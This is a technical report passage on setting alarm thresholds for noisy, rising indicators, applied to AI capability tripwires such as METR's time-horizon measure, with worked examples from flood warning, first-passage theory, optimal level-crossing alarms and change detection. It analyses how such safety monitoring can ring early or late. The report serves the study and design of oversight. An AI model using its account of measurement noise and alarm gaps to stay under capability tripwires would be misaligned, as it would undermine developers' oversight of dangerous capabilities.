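# Threshold alarms on rising indicators: false alarms, late detection and AI tripwires

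## What a threshold alarm on a rising indicator has to do

A threshold alarm is a rule, agreed in advance, that starts a response when a repeated measurement reaches a set value. Flood engineers use such rules for sea level, and AI developers have included them in their safety policies since late 2023. Any noisy, rising measurement poses the same difficulty, because a low threshold sets off the alarm early or needlessly, while a high one sets it off too late to act.

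An AI developer may worry, for example, that its models will become able to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. It tests each new model for this ability, and the scores rise from one model to the next. If a model ever becomes good enough to give serious help, the developer will need refusals that users cannot talk the model out of, and security that stops a thief from copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These safeguards take months to build, so the developer has to start work on them because of a test score, while its models are still harmless.

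Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls this kind of rule an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not. He reserves it for safeguards that are slow or costly, which developers wait to add and therefore need an alarm for. They can add quick, cheap safeguards as soon as a risk looks even somewhat plausible.

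In this case the test score is the *indicator*, a quantity that the developer measures repeatedly because it tracks the danger. Its true value rises at a rate called the *trend*, and each reading differs from the true value by a random amount called the *measurement noise*. The *harm threshold* is the true value at which the danger becomes unacceptable. It lies somewhere above the level of today's models, and the developer knows it only roughly. The developer picks a lower *alarm threshold*, the reading at which the response starts. People in AI commonly call this a "tripwire", though Karnofsky uses that word for the dangerous ability itself. The *margin* (developers also say "safety buffer") is the distance from the alarm threshold up to the best estimate of the harm threshold. The *lead time* is the time the response needs before it protects anyone.

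A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. These are the most common thresholds in developers' policies, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They are usually written in words, so somebody has to turn each one into a test.

Most such tests are much easier than the dangerous task itself. A model that cannot answer questions about pathogens is very unlikely to be able to coach an amateur through making one, so a poor score is reassuring, but a good score shows little because coaching is much harder than answering questions. These are therefore *rule-out tests*, meant to show that a model is below the threshold, and failing to show this counts as an alarm. The alarm means that the developer can no longer be sure the model is below the threshold,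 which may happen well before the model is dangerous. As a backstop, Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could in principle run within a year or so, such as having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed even that test might still be harmless in the world, but there would be no practical test left to prove it.

### Four outcomes

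| | Harm threshold reached within the stated period | Harm threshold not reached within the stated period |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm rings** | Timely alarm, if at least the lead time remains | False alarm: the developer pays for safeguards or delay that nobody needed yet |
| **No alarm, or one too late to help** | Late or missed alarm: the danger arrives before the safeguards | Correct silence |

A *late alarm* comes less than the lead time before the indicator crosses the harm threshold, or after it has crossed. It belongs in the same category as a missed alarm because both leave people unprotected for a while.

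Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time*, use a table of the same shape for Dutch flood defence, where a false alarm is a "regretful action". They define the chance of a false alarm as the chance that a reading passes the trigger under today's conditions, and the chance of a correct alarm as the chance that it does so when the defence is no longer good enough. Raising the trigger lowers both. They conclude that if no trigger keeps both false alarms and missed alarms acceptably rare, the indicator is too poor to guide decisions, and the planner should find a better one or build the robust defence straight away.

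### Why a rising indicator is different

That calculation compares two fixed states of the world. It suits a stationary indicator, one whose true value stays constant until something changes, such as the diameter of parts from a well-adjusted machine. In their flood case, Raso and colleagues use an indicator that is close to stationary, the rate of sea level rise averaged over ten years, with 10 millimetres a year as an example of a trigger. This rate may well stay constant even as the sea rises past almost any given height.

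A developer that monitors test scores is monitoring the indicator's level. If the trend holds, the indicator will eventually cross any fixed level, including the harm threshold, so asking whether it will cross is not very useful without a date. The rise also means that there are two kinds of false alarm. A *groundless alarm* goes off because of noise, or because of a rise that then stops, and the indicator does not reach the harm threshold. An *early alarm* goes off for a danger that does come, but after the stated period. On a steadily rising indicator, most false alarms are early ones.

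An early alarm counts as false if the indicator does not reach the harm threshold within a chosen period. An alarm that rings eighteen months before the threshold is reached is false if that period is one year but correct if it is two, so a false-alarm rate means very little without its period. A groundless alarm wastes the developer's whole response, whereas an early one leads the developer to run safeguards for some months before it needs them.

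None of this helps much when an alarm goes off, because trends can stall, and no one can yet tell an early alarm from a groundless one. But it does mean that errors should be measured by how early or late the alarm is, as well as by how likely they are. An alarm three weeks late falls in the same cell of the table as one a year late, although they are very different failures.

### Three questions that need different mathematics

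"Will the indicator cross this level soon?" is a forecasting question. Answering it means using the present value, the trend and the noise to estimate probabilities for a range of dates. Noise complicates this because a reading can cross the level well before the true value does.

Deciding whether an indicator's behaviour has changed is a detection problem. For a rising indicator, "no change" means that the old trend continues. Statisticians judge a detection rule by its *mean time to false alarm*, the average number of readings before it raises an alarm when nothing has changed, and its *detection delay*, the time between a real change or crossing and the alarm. A more sensitive rule shortens both, so it detects changes sooner but gives more false alarms.

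In a current case, described in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined internal data at the developer Anthropic. It concluded in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was possible. Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. If the speed-up began around October 2025, METR's report came about a year later, although a technical document for one of Anthropic's models had already given a figure of 1.7.

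Unlike forecasting or detection, deciding when to act requires weighing costs. If safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent a harm of 20 units, they are worth starting once the chance of needing them passes 5 percent. If the harm is 2 units, the chance has to pass 50 percent. Waiting for another reading provides more information but leaves less time to act. Raso and colleagues call the choice of trigger partly political because it shifts costs and benefits between people. In the AI case, the developer bears the cost of a delayed release, while much of the harm from a missed alarm would fall on others.

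### A worked example: the time horizon

METR also publishes an indicator with error bars, which makes it a good one to calculate with. The *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. (Another candidate is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, one score per AI model that the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks.)

METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity against the clock, and for tasks that nobody has timed successfully it estimates the human time. Each model then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success, *p*, on a task that takes a human the time *t*:

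$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

The number *β* sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is and that models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours. The tasks are also tidier than most real work.

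Time horizons grow by multiplication, so the example uses the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon as its indicator. One unit is one doubling, whether from one hour to two or from eight to sixteen. Equal steps on this scale are not always equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of task length, which makes the logarithm a fair choice for recent models.

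**The trend is three doublings a year, or one every four months.** *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found a doubling about every seven months over 2019–2025. In January, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and estimated the doubling time at 131 days counting from 2023 and 89 days counting from 2024. These are equivalent to 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year, so three is within the range and closer to the more cautious 2.8.

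**The measurement spread, meaning the standard deviation of the noise, is half a doubling.** In the January table, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The upper end is 4.3 times the lower, a difference of 2.1 doublings. If this is a 95 percent interval, it spans about 3.9 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 0.54 doublings. The same calculation gives 0.52 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.37 for its older o3.

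A spread of half a doubling is too small for the strongest models, because few tasks are hard enough to test them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, a horizon of about 12 hours and an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which makes the spread 0.93 doublings. METR now labels readings above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were still getting harder to measure.

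**This report assumes a lead time of six months.** The Frontier Model Forum says only that addressing severe risks before release may take "significant resources and lead-time". METR's testing alone takes at least one to two weeks, and a developer that needs a similar test loses that time before it has a reading.

In six months the trend covers one and a half doublings, a factor of 2.8. Suppose, for the arithmetic only, that the harm threshold is a horizon of 32 hours. The true horizon is then 11.3 hours when exactly six months remain. If the developer puts the alarm threshold there, and the noise follows a bell curve, one test has these chances of setting it off:

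| Time left before the harm threshold | True time horizon | Chance that one reading rings the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 5.7 hours | 2% |
| 8 months | 8 hours | 16% |
| 6 months | 11.3 hours | 50% |
| 4 months | 16 hours | 84% |
| 2 months | 22.6 hours | 98% |

A spread of half a doubling equals two months of trend. A model tested with only four months left has about a one in six chance of not setting off the alarm, and with the wider spread of Claude Opus 4.6, the chance is nearly one in three. A margin that covers only the lead time is therefore too small, and the developer has to add an allowance for noise.

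The next test will only partly correct a bad reading, because models share some of the errors. They are all tested on the same tasks, and METR (2026) judged in March that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. If the tasks understate what AI can do, they will understate it for the next model too, and the alarm will again fail to go off. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post whose code was almost entirely written by AI, gives an idea of how large a shared error can be. A systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or nearly five months of trend, but changed doubling times by less than 10 percent.

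Shared errors therefore do the most damage to an alarm on the indicator's level. They affect an alarm on the trend less, because they largely cancel when models are compared on the same tasks. But the tasks sometimes change. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated a smaller group of models, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. This would have looked like an acceleration, but METR thinks the likely cause is that the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

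## Predicting when a noisy indicator will cross a level

The oldest results about level crossings concern quantities that vary around a fixed average, such as the height of the sea at a harbour wall, where an engineer wants to know how often the water will top the wall. A developer who wants to predict when a rising time horizon will pass a level needs different mathematics.

### Rice's formula

In the 1940s the engineer Stephen Rice worked out how often a randomly varying quantity crosses a level *u*. Take a very short time *dt*. A quantity rising at speed *v* crosses *u* in that time only if it starts less than *v dt* below it. The chance of that is *f(u) v dt*, where *f(u)* is the probability density at the level (roughly, how much of its time the quantity spends there). Averaging over all speeds gives the number of upward crossings per unit of time:

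$$\nu(u) = f(u)\cdot E\left[v^{+} \mid x = u\right]$$

The second factor is the average speed of the quantity when it is at the level, where a fall counts as zero.

The formula becomes very short for a stationary Gaussian process. "Stationary" means that the average, the spread and the pattern of variation stay the same over time, and "Gaussian" means that the values follow bell curves, both singly and jointly. *Level crossings and other level functionals of stationary Gaussian processes*, a survey of the field, gives the count for both directions. Half of these crossings are upward:

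$$\nu(u) = \nu_0\, e^{-u^2/2}$$

Here *u* is the height of the level above the average, in standard deviations, and *ν*₀ is the rate of upward crossings of the average itself. Suppose the sea rises through its average ten times a year. It will rise through a level two standard deviations above the average about 1.4 times a year, three about once every nine years, and four about once every 300 years. An engineer can use these figures to choose the height of a sea wall.

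The crossing-rate formula is no use for a time horizon that doubles every four months, because it gives the same rate for next year as for last year and has the quantity crossing back down as often as it crosses up. Also, according to the survey, the expected number of crossings is finite only if the process is smooth enough, and a random walk in continuous time isn't. Once it touches a level, it crosses back and forth infinitely often within any interval that follows, however short. Counting crossings therefore doesn't work for such a process, but the first crossing still happens at a definite time.

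### First-passage times

Mathematicians call that date the *first-passage time*. The simplest model for it on a rising indicator is a random walk with drift:

$$X(t) = \mu t + \sigma B(t)$$

The trend is *μ*, and *B(t)* is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose change over a time *t* follows a bell curve with variance *t*. The number *σ* sets how strongly the indicator wanders from its trend. If the level lies a distance *a* above the starting point, the first-passage time follows a distribution called the inverse Gaussian:

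$$f(t) = \frac{a}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi t^3}}\,\exp\left(-\frac{(a-\mu t)^2}{2\sigma^2 t}\right), \qquad \text{mean } \frac{a}{\mu}, \qquad \text{variance } \frac{a\sigma^2}{\mu^3}$$

The mean crossing time is distance divided by speed, or *a/μ*. After that time, the walk has built up a variance of *σ²a/μ* around its trend. Dividing a gap in height by *μ* turns it into a gap in time, which divides the variance by *μ²* and gives *σ²a/μ³*. This shortcut gives the exact answer.

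Reliability engineers use this model for wear. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know about Degradation Models* (2025), a tutorial, treats a part as failed when its wear first reaches a fixed threshold. Measured wear, like measured AI capability, mostly increases, and somebody has to act before it reaches the threshold.

Suppose today's true time horizon is 4 hours and the harm threshold is 32 hours, three doublings away. The trend is three doublings a year, as before. Let *σ* be 0.6 doublings over one year, a value chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple. The mean first-passage time is then 3/3 = 1 year. The variance is 3 × 0.36/27 = 0.04, so the standard deviation is 0.2 years, or 2.4 months. The crossing has a 9 percent chance of coming within nine months and an 11 percent chance of taking longer than fifteen months.

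Because the variance has *μ³* in its denominator, the crossing date is much harder to predict when the trend is slow. If the trend were half as fast, the mean would double to two years, but the standard deviation would nearly triple, to 6.8 months. With no trend, the walk still reaches the level eventually, but, as *On competing risk and degradation processes* points out, the mean and variance of the crossing time are both infinite.

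### Real fluctuation and measurement noise

So far the indicator has wandered and the developer has seen it perfectly. Real readings also contain an error *ε*:

$$Y(t) = x_0 + \mu t + \sigma B(t) + \varepsilon$$

*Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis* (2026) uses a model with all of these parts and also lets the starting value *x*₀ and the trend differ between machines. It uses Brownian motion because the alternatives require wear that never reverses, but real data go down as well as up.

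Random changes in the true time horizon and random measurement errors look alike on a chart, but only changes in the true horizon affect when the danger arrives. For example, a new training method could lift the true horizon past the harm threshold ahead of schedule, whereas a lucky test run would raise only the reading. Real fluctuations also accumulate, because next month's progress starts from wherever this month's ended, while an independent error affects only one reading.

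This gives a way to tell them apart. When two readings are a time Δ apart and their errors are independent with standard deviation *s*, the variance of the difference between them is

$$\sigma^2\Delta + 2s^2$$

and only the first part grows with the gap. In the example, *s* is half a doubling. Over one month, real fluctuation contributes 0.03 and noise contributes 0.5, so noise makes up 94 percent of the variation in monthly changes. Over a year the figures are 0.36 and 0.5. A developer who compares this month's score with last month's learns almost nothing about whether progress has sped up.

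Another way to estimate the noise is to test the same model twice. The model's ability stays fixed, so any difference between the two scores must be noise. But this method misses any error that the two tests share.

### Why frequent testing rings the alarm early

The simplest rule is to sound the alarm at the first reading above the alarm threshold. This rule sounds the alarm early more often than late. The noise is as likely to push a reading down as up, but every test is another chance for it to push one above the threshold, and a single high reading sets off the alarm.

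For this calculation, leave out real fluctuation, so that the true value rises steadily by a quarter of a doubling a month. That is half a standard deviation of the noise. Suppose also that one of the tests falls exactly on the day of the true crossing and that the errors are independent. Each earlier test then has the following chance of setting off the alarm:

| Months before the true crossing | Distance below the level, in standard deviations of noise | Chance of a reading above the level |
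|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 30.9% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 15.9% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.1% |

The alarm stays silent until the crossing only if every earlier reading falls below the level. With monthly tests the chance of that is

$$0.691 \times 0.841 \times 0.933 \times 0.977 \times 0.994 \times 0.999 \approx 0.53$$

so the alarm rings before the true crossing about 47 percent of the time. With quarterly tests, only the readings at three months and six months (and earlier ones, which hardly matter) can ring it early. The chance of silence is 0.933 × 0.999 = 0.93, and the alarm is early about 7 percent of the time. Weekly tests would ring early 98 percent of the time.

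Quarterly testing delays the alarm by an average of about 1.8 months compared with monthly testing, which is nearly a third of a six-month lead time. Averaged over all the possible dates, the monthly alarm rings half a month before the true crossing and the quarterly alarm rings 1.3 months after it. In the schedule above, the quarterly alarm also has a 47 percent chance of coming at least three months late, because the test on the crossing day has only an even chance of setting it off and the next test is three months later.

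The figures of 47 and 7 percent depend on where the tests fall. If the crossing is equally likely to come at any point between two tests, the chance of an early alarm rises to 61 percent for monthly tests and 26 percent for quarterly ones, because the last test before the crossing is then usually closer to it. The average dates stay the same.

The chance of an early alarm also depends on whether the tests' errors are independent. If the tests shared all of their error, extra tests would not make an early alarm more likely. With one test falling on the crossing day, the monthly alarm would then be early 31 percent of the time, instead of 47 percent with independent errors, and the quarterly alarm would still be early about 7 percent of the time. Real tests of AI models fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared error.

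Testing more often makes the alarm date more predictable if the developer also raises the threshold. A developer who tests monthly can raise the threshold by 0.44 doublings, from 11.3 hours to about 15, and the alarm will go off on the same average date as the quarterly one. The standard deviation of that date will be 1.5 months instead of 2.0. It is a mistake to change the testing schedule without adjusting the threshold. A developer who starts testing four times as often and keeps the same threshold unintentionally makes the alarm more sensitive.

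### The optimal alarm

The first-reading rule ignores everything before the latest test, which is most of the data. A small group of mostly Swedish statisticians looked for the best possible rule. De Maré (1980), in *Optimal Prediction of Catastrophes with Applications to Gaussian Processes*, called an alarm system optimal if it gives the fewest false alarms among systems that detect catastrophes with a set high probability. In this literature, a "catastrophe" is any upward crossing of a chosen level. Lindgren (1980), in *Model Processes in Nonlinear Prediction with Application to Detection and Alarm*, worked out how to evaluate alarms that use several predictions at once. Lindgren (1985), in *Optimal Prediction of Level Crossings in Gaussian Processes and Sequences*, put de Maré's result in a simple form.

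*Prediction of Catastrophes in Space over Time* (Baxevani, Wilson and Scotto, 2011) gives the general argument for an alarm that may be on for only a fixed share of the time. Each possible pattern of data *y* is ranked by how likely it is at a time *h* before a crossing, divided by how likely it is at an ordinary moment. Patterns with a high ratio catch the most crossings per hour of alarm, so the system should choose those first as triggers and stop adding patterns when the permitted alarm time is used up. The same reasoning gives the most powerful statistical test for a given error rate.

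For a Gaussian process and a single level *u*, the rule is to sound the alarm when

$$f(u \mid y)\cdot \dot\sigma\,\Psi\left(\frac{\dot\mu}{\dot\sigma}\right) \ge k, \qquad \Psi(z) = \varphi(z) + z\,\Phi(z)$$

The first factor is the probability density, given the data so far, that the process will be at the level after the warning time *h*. The rest is the expected upward slope at that moment. Here *μ̇* is the predicted slope if the process is at the level, *σ̇* is its uncertainty, and *φ* and *Φ* are the density and cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The constant *k* sets how much alarm time the system uses.

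This is Rice's formula again, density times upward speed, but applied to one future moment and using all the data. The optimal alarm therefore needs both the predicted level and the predicted slope, since a process that is close to the level but falling is not about to cross it from below.

The predicted slope has a large effect on *Ψ*, which is 0.40 when the slope is zero, 1.08 when it is +1 and 0.08 when it is −1, measured in standard deviations of the slope's uncertainty. Suppose an alarm rings for a flat process when the predicted value is within one standard deviation of the level. The same alarm rings within 1.7 standard deviations if the slope is +1, and never rings if the slope is −1.

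An alarm based only on the predicted level treats all three cases alike. If its threshold is low enough to catch steep rises early, it also sounds whenever a process drifts near the level and turns back. With a threshold high enough to avoid those false alarms, the alarm sounds only when a steep rise has nearly reached the level. Forecasting makes this worse because the best forecast of a stationary process is usually closer to the average than the process itself, so the predicted value lags during a sudden rise. In Lindgren's example, the alarm on predicted level tended to sound late, while the optimal alarm located the crossings more precisely and gave earlier warning.

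Later work by the same circle of researchers supports the optimal rule. In *Optimal prediction of catastrophes in autoregressive moving-average processes*, Svensson, Holst and colleagues (1996) tested it on a standard family of time-series models, in which each value depends on earlier values and earlier random shocks. They found it "far better" than the alarm based on the predicted level, both in theory and in simulation, and an approximation that needed less computation performed almost as well. Yet thirty years after de Maré's paper, Grage, Holst and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Level crossing prediction with neural networks* that, as far as they knew, hardly anyone had used the solution.

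### Floods and tides

The main test on a working problem came from flood warning. *Alarm characteristics for a flood warning system with deterministic components* (Beckman, Holst and Lindgren, 1990) evaluated a predictor of water level that combined a part reflecting outside information with a statistical forecast of the remaining error. Sounding the alarm whenever this predictor reached a certain level tended to give either too many alarms or alarms out of phase with the floods. An alarm out of phase may still be near a flood, so a simple count of hits could include warnings that came at the wrong time to be useful.

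The outside information in such a system is often the tide, which breaks the assumption of stationarity because the average level is predictably higher at high tide. Lindgren had already extended the theory to this case in *Prediction of level crossings for normal processes containing deterministic components* (1979). He split the process into a part he could calculate accurately in advance and a random part he had to predict statistically. The known part can be periodic or a sum of periodic parts, such as a tide.

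Astronomers can calculate the tides from the motion of the moon and the sun, but the only evidence for the trend in AI time horizons is the same short series of readings that the alarm monitors. A developer therefore can't treat the trend as known and only the deviations from it as random. The trend also isn't periodic, so a developer could not use the 1979 results without modifying them.

### Martin's version with a Kalman filter

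*A State-Space Approach to Optimal Level-Crossing Prediction for Linear Gaussian Processes* (Martin, 2010) brought the theory closer to engineering practice at NASA. It uses a Kalman filter to estimate a system's hidden state from noisy readings. After each reading, the filter moves its estimate part of the way from the predicted value towards the new reading. The noisier the readings, the less the estimate moves.

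In the running example, with monthly tests, a known trend and the illustrative *σ* of 0.6, the filter settles at a step of 29 percent. Its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.27 doublings, compared with 0.5 for a single reading. If the errors are independent, the filter therefore cuts the uncertainty from two months of trend to about one. Frequent tests then improve the estimate, instead of only creating more chances for noise to cause a false alarm.

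Martin also separates the critical level from the alarm level, his terms for the harm threshold and the alarm threshold. He compared three alarms for the event that a reading leaves a safe band at least once in the next *d* steps:

- The "redline" alarm rings when the current reading passes the alarm level.
- The "predictive" alarm rings when the forecast for *d* steps ahead passes the alarm level.
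- The optimal alarm rings when the probability of the event, given all readings so far, passes a chosen value *P*.

He scored them on how well they separated periods that led to a crossing from periods that did not, across all possible settings. The optimal alarm beat both others at every critical level and every warning time he tried. All three got worse as the warning time grew from 2 steps to 24. Setting up the exact version took 81 minutes of computing, but two approximations took about a minute and lost very little except at low critical levels. One of them has a simple form. For the upper edge of the band, *L*, it rings when the forecast for any of the next *d* steps reaches

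$$L + \sqrt{V}\,\Phi^{-1}(P)$$

where *V* is the variance of the forecast. If *P* is 5 percent, this lies 1.64 standard deviations below the critical level. The margin therefore comes from the forecast's own uncertainty, and it widens for steps further ahead.

The comparison used a simulated process that met every assumption of the theory, so the gap between the alarms shows what is possible when the model is right. Martin defines the "event" by the measured value, including its noise, which suits an engine controller that shuts the engine down based on a reading. The danger from an AI model depends on its true ability, so a developer would have to calculate the probability that this hidden state will cross the level.

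Most proposed AI tripwires are redline alarms, which compare the latest score with a fixed number and ignore how fast scores are rising. Suppose the time horizon is 8 hours, two doublings below the harm threshold of 32 hours. It will reach that threshold in twelve months at two doublings a year, or in six months at four. A redline alarm responds the same way in both cases. Using the slope helps only if the pace of progress varies, because a developer could set the alarm threshold to suit a constant pace.

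### Which assumptions fail for a new technology

**Stationarity is the assumption that fails most clearly.** The theory defines a good alarm by long-run frequencies, such as the share of crossings that had an alarm *h* hours earlier. A harbour has many past high waters from which to estimate that share, but an AI capability crosses its harm threshold only once, so there are no earlier crossings to learn from. Baxevani and colleagues treat only extreme events that arise from the natural variation of a process, not those that a trend makes more frequent, as they expect with global warming. The advice to sound the alarm based on the probability of a crossing within the lead time still applies. One can calculate that probability for a rising process too, but the proof that this gives the fewest false alarms relied on stationarity.

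**The assumption that errors follow a bell curve is also doubtful.** METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 extends from 1.2 doublings below the estimate to 2.5 doublings above it. Assuming symmetric errors would understate the chance that the model is much more capable than estimated. The true indicator may also jump when somebody finds a better training method, but Brownian motion has no jumps.

*On the optimal prediction of extreme events in heavy-tailed time series* (Verma, Stoev and Chen, 2024) extends the theory of optimal alarms to processes in which extreme values are far more common than a bell curve allows. Among alarms that ring equally often, it defines the best as the one with the highest precision, the chance that the event follows when the alarm rings. For one large class of these processes, the best predictor is the most recent observation, so a redline alarm would be optimal.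 Whether the slope helps therefore depends on the process. The paper applies the theory to solar flares, where elaborate machine-learning methods have not beaten more basic ones. But its time series are still stationary, and there are years of satellite measurements to fit.

The formulas above take *μ* and *σ* as given, but a developer has to estimate them from a handful of models. In the worked case, METR's two estimates of the recent trend, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings a year, give mean first-passage times of 12.9 and 8.8 months. The gap between these times is larger than the 2.4-month standard deviation from real fluctuation, so the width of the inverse Gaussian badly understates the uncertainty in the date.

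### What Bayesian versions do about unknown parameters

A Bayesian alarm gives a weight to each plausible value of each parameter. Each new reading shifts the weights towards the values that predicted it best. The alarm then uses the weighted average of the crossing probabilities that these values give. Baxevani and colleagues credit Turkman with the first Bayesian version of the optimal alarm, for processes in which each reading depends only on the one before. They credit Antunes and colleagues with extending it to processes in which each reading depends on more than one earlier reading.

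The averaging matters even in a simple case. Suppose the two METR trends get equal weight and *σ* is again 0.6. The chance that the time horizon goes from 4 hours to 32 within nine months is 5 percent for the slower trend and 59 percent for the faster one, which averages to 32 percent. A developer who first averaged the trends, to 3.45 doublings a year, and then calculated the chance would get 24 percent. That figure is too low because the faster trend raises the chance by more than the slower one lowers it.

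Some practical methods only partly account for uncertainty about the drift. *A Joint Chance-Constrained Stochastic Programming Approach* (2022), which schedules maintenance in power systems, uses sensor readings to make Bayesian updates to its estimate of a component's drift. It then puts the updated average drift into the inverse Gaussian formula for the component's remaining life. This is the same shortcut, and it is harmless when sensors report often enough to estimate the drift precisely, but a few AI models a year would provide too little data for that.

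The full calculation also has drawbacks. Martin grants that the Bayesian approach allows more flexible models, but notes that it still takes much more computing and requires a clear statement of how serious each kind of error is. Computing time is no obstacle for a developer who tests monthly, but the choice of starting weights is a bigger problem. With so few readings, the weights largely determine the answer, and two reasonable people can choose different ones. The weights also cover only the possibilities included in the model. If the model assumes a constant trend, each new reading narrows the estimate of that trend, so the estimate will adjust slowly when the trend changes.

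## Detecting a change from a stream of noisy readings

Statisticians have separate methods, called sequential or quickest change detection, for noticing that a trend has changed. Readings arrive one at a time, their distribution changes at some unknown moment, and after each reading somebody has to decide whether to sound the alarm or wait for more data.

To apply these methods to a rising indicator, the developer can subtract the value that the old trend predicts from each reading and divide the difference by the measurement spread. Before the change, these deviations average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. In the running example, the spread is half a doubling, so a deviation of +1 is a time horizon 41 percent above the trend line. Suppose the change is a jump of one spread, after which the deviations average 1.

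### Why judging each reading alone is slow

The oldest rule is the control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed for factories around 1930. It raises an alarm when the latest reading passes a fixed limit. If the limit is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, one reading in a hundred passes it by chance when nothing has changed, so the mean time to false alarm is 100 readings. If the mean then jumps by one standard deviation, each reading has only a 9 percent chance of passing the limit, and the alarm takes 11 readings on average.

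This rule throws away most of the data. Six deviations in a row close to +1 would be good evidence of a change, since six readings taken without a change have only a 0.7 percent chance of averaging that much, but none of the six would pass the limit. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, call this "information loss". They also note that Shewhart's rule gives the highest possible chance of sounding the alarm on the same reading at which the change occurs.

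### Wald's sequential test

To use all the readings, one needs a way of adding up evidence. Abraham Wald's sequential analysis, published in the 1940s, supplied it. Let *f*₀ be the probability density of a reading before the change and *f*₁ the density after it. The evidence in a reading *x* is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the reading is under *f*₁ than under *f*₀. For bell curves with averages 0 and 1 it is very simple:

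$$\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)} = x - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A deviation above ½ is evidence for a change, and one below ½ is evidence against it. The evidence averages −½ per reading before the change and +½ after it.

Wald's test decides whether every reading in a series comes from *f*₀ or every reading comes from *f*₁. The tester keeps a running total of the evidence and stops when the total reaches an upper or a lower boundary. If each kind of error may happen 5 percent of the time, the boundaries are roughly log 19 and −log 19, or ±2.9. A test with a fixed number of readings needs 11 for the same error rates. Wald's test needs between five and seven on average, because it stops early when the evidence is clear.

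As it stands, the test doesn't suit an alarm, because an indicator may follow the old trend for years before leaving it. After 20 readings on the old trend, the total is around −10. If the indicator then jumps by one spread, it takes about 20 more readings just to bring the total back to zero.

### CUSUM

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page solved this problem by not letting the total fall below zero. His rule, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, updates one number after each reading:

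$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + \log\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right), \qquad S_0 = 0$$

The alarm sounds when *S* reaches a chosen level. In effect, the rule runs Wald's test with a lower boundary of zero and restarts it whenever *S* reaches zero.

For a one-spread jump, an alarm level of 2.84 gives a mean time to false alarm of about 100 readings. Here are ten made-up deviations, with the jump just after the fourth:

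| Reading | Deviation | Evidence (deviation − 0.5) | Running sum *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.8 (alarm) |

The third reading raises the sum, but the fourth returns it to zero. After the jump the sum climbs, dips once and passes 2.84 at the tenth reading, the sixth since the jump. Shewhart's rule would still not have raised an alarm, because no deviation reaches 2.33. The sum can also be used to estimate when the change began. It was last at zero after reading 4, so the most likely start is reading 5.

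### The Shiryaev and Shiryaev–Roberts rules

In the early 1960s Albert Shiryaev approached the problem through probability. If the change has a fixed chance *ρ* of happening before each new reading, the probability *p* that it has already happened can be updated in two steps, which Veeravalli and Banerjee describe in *Quickest Change Detection* (2012). The first step allows for a change since the last reading, which raises *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*ρ*. The second uses Bayes' rule to adjust this figure up or down according to the likelihood ratio of the new reading. The alarm rings when *p* passes a chosen value.

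With *ρ* at 5 percent, the ten readings above give a probability of 8 percent after reading 4, 69 percent after reading 7, 64 percent after reading 8 and 92 percent after reading 10. An alarm set at 90 percent would go off at the same reading as CUSUM. This probability would be easier for a developer to explain to a board than a cumulative sum, but it depends on *ρ*, which somebody has to choose.

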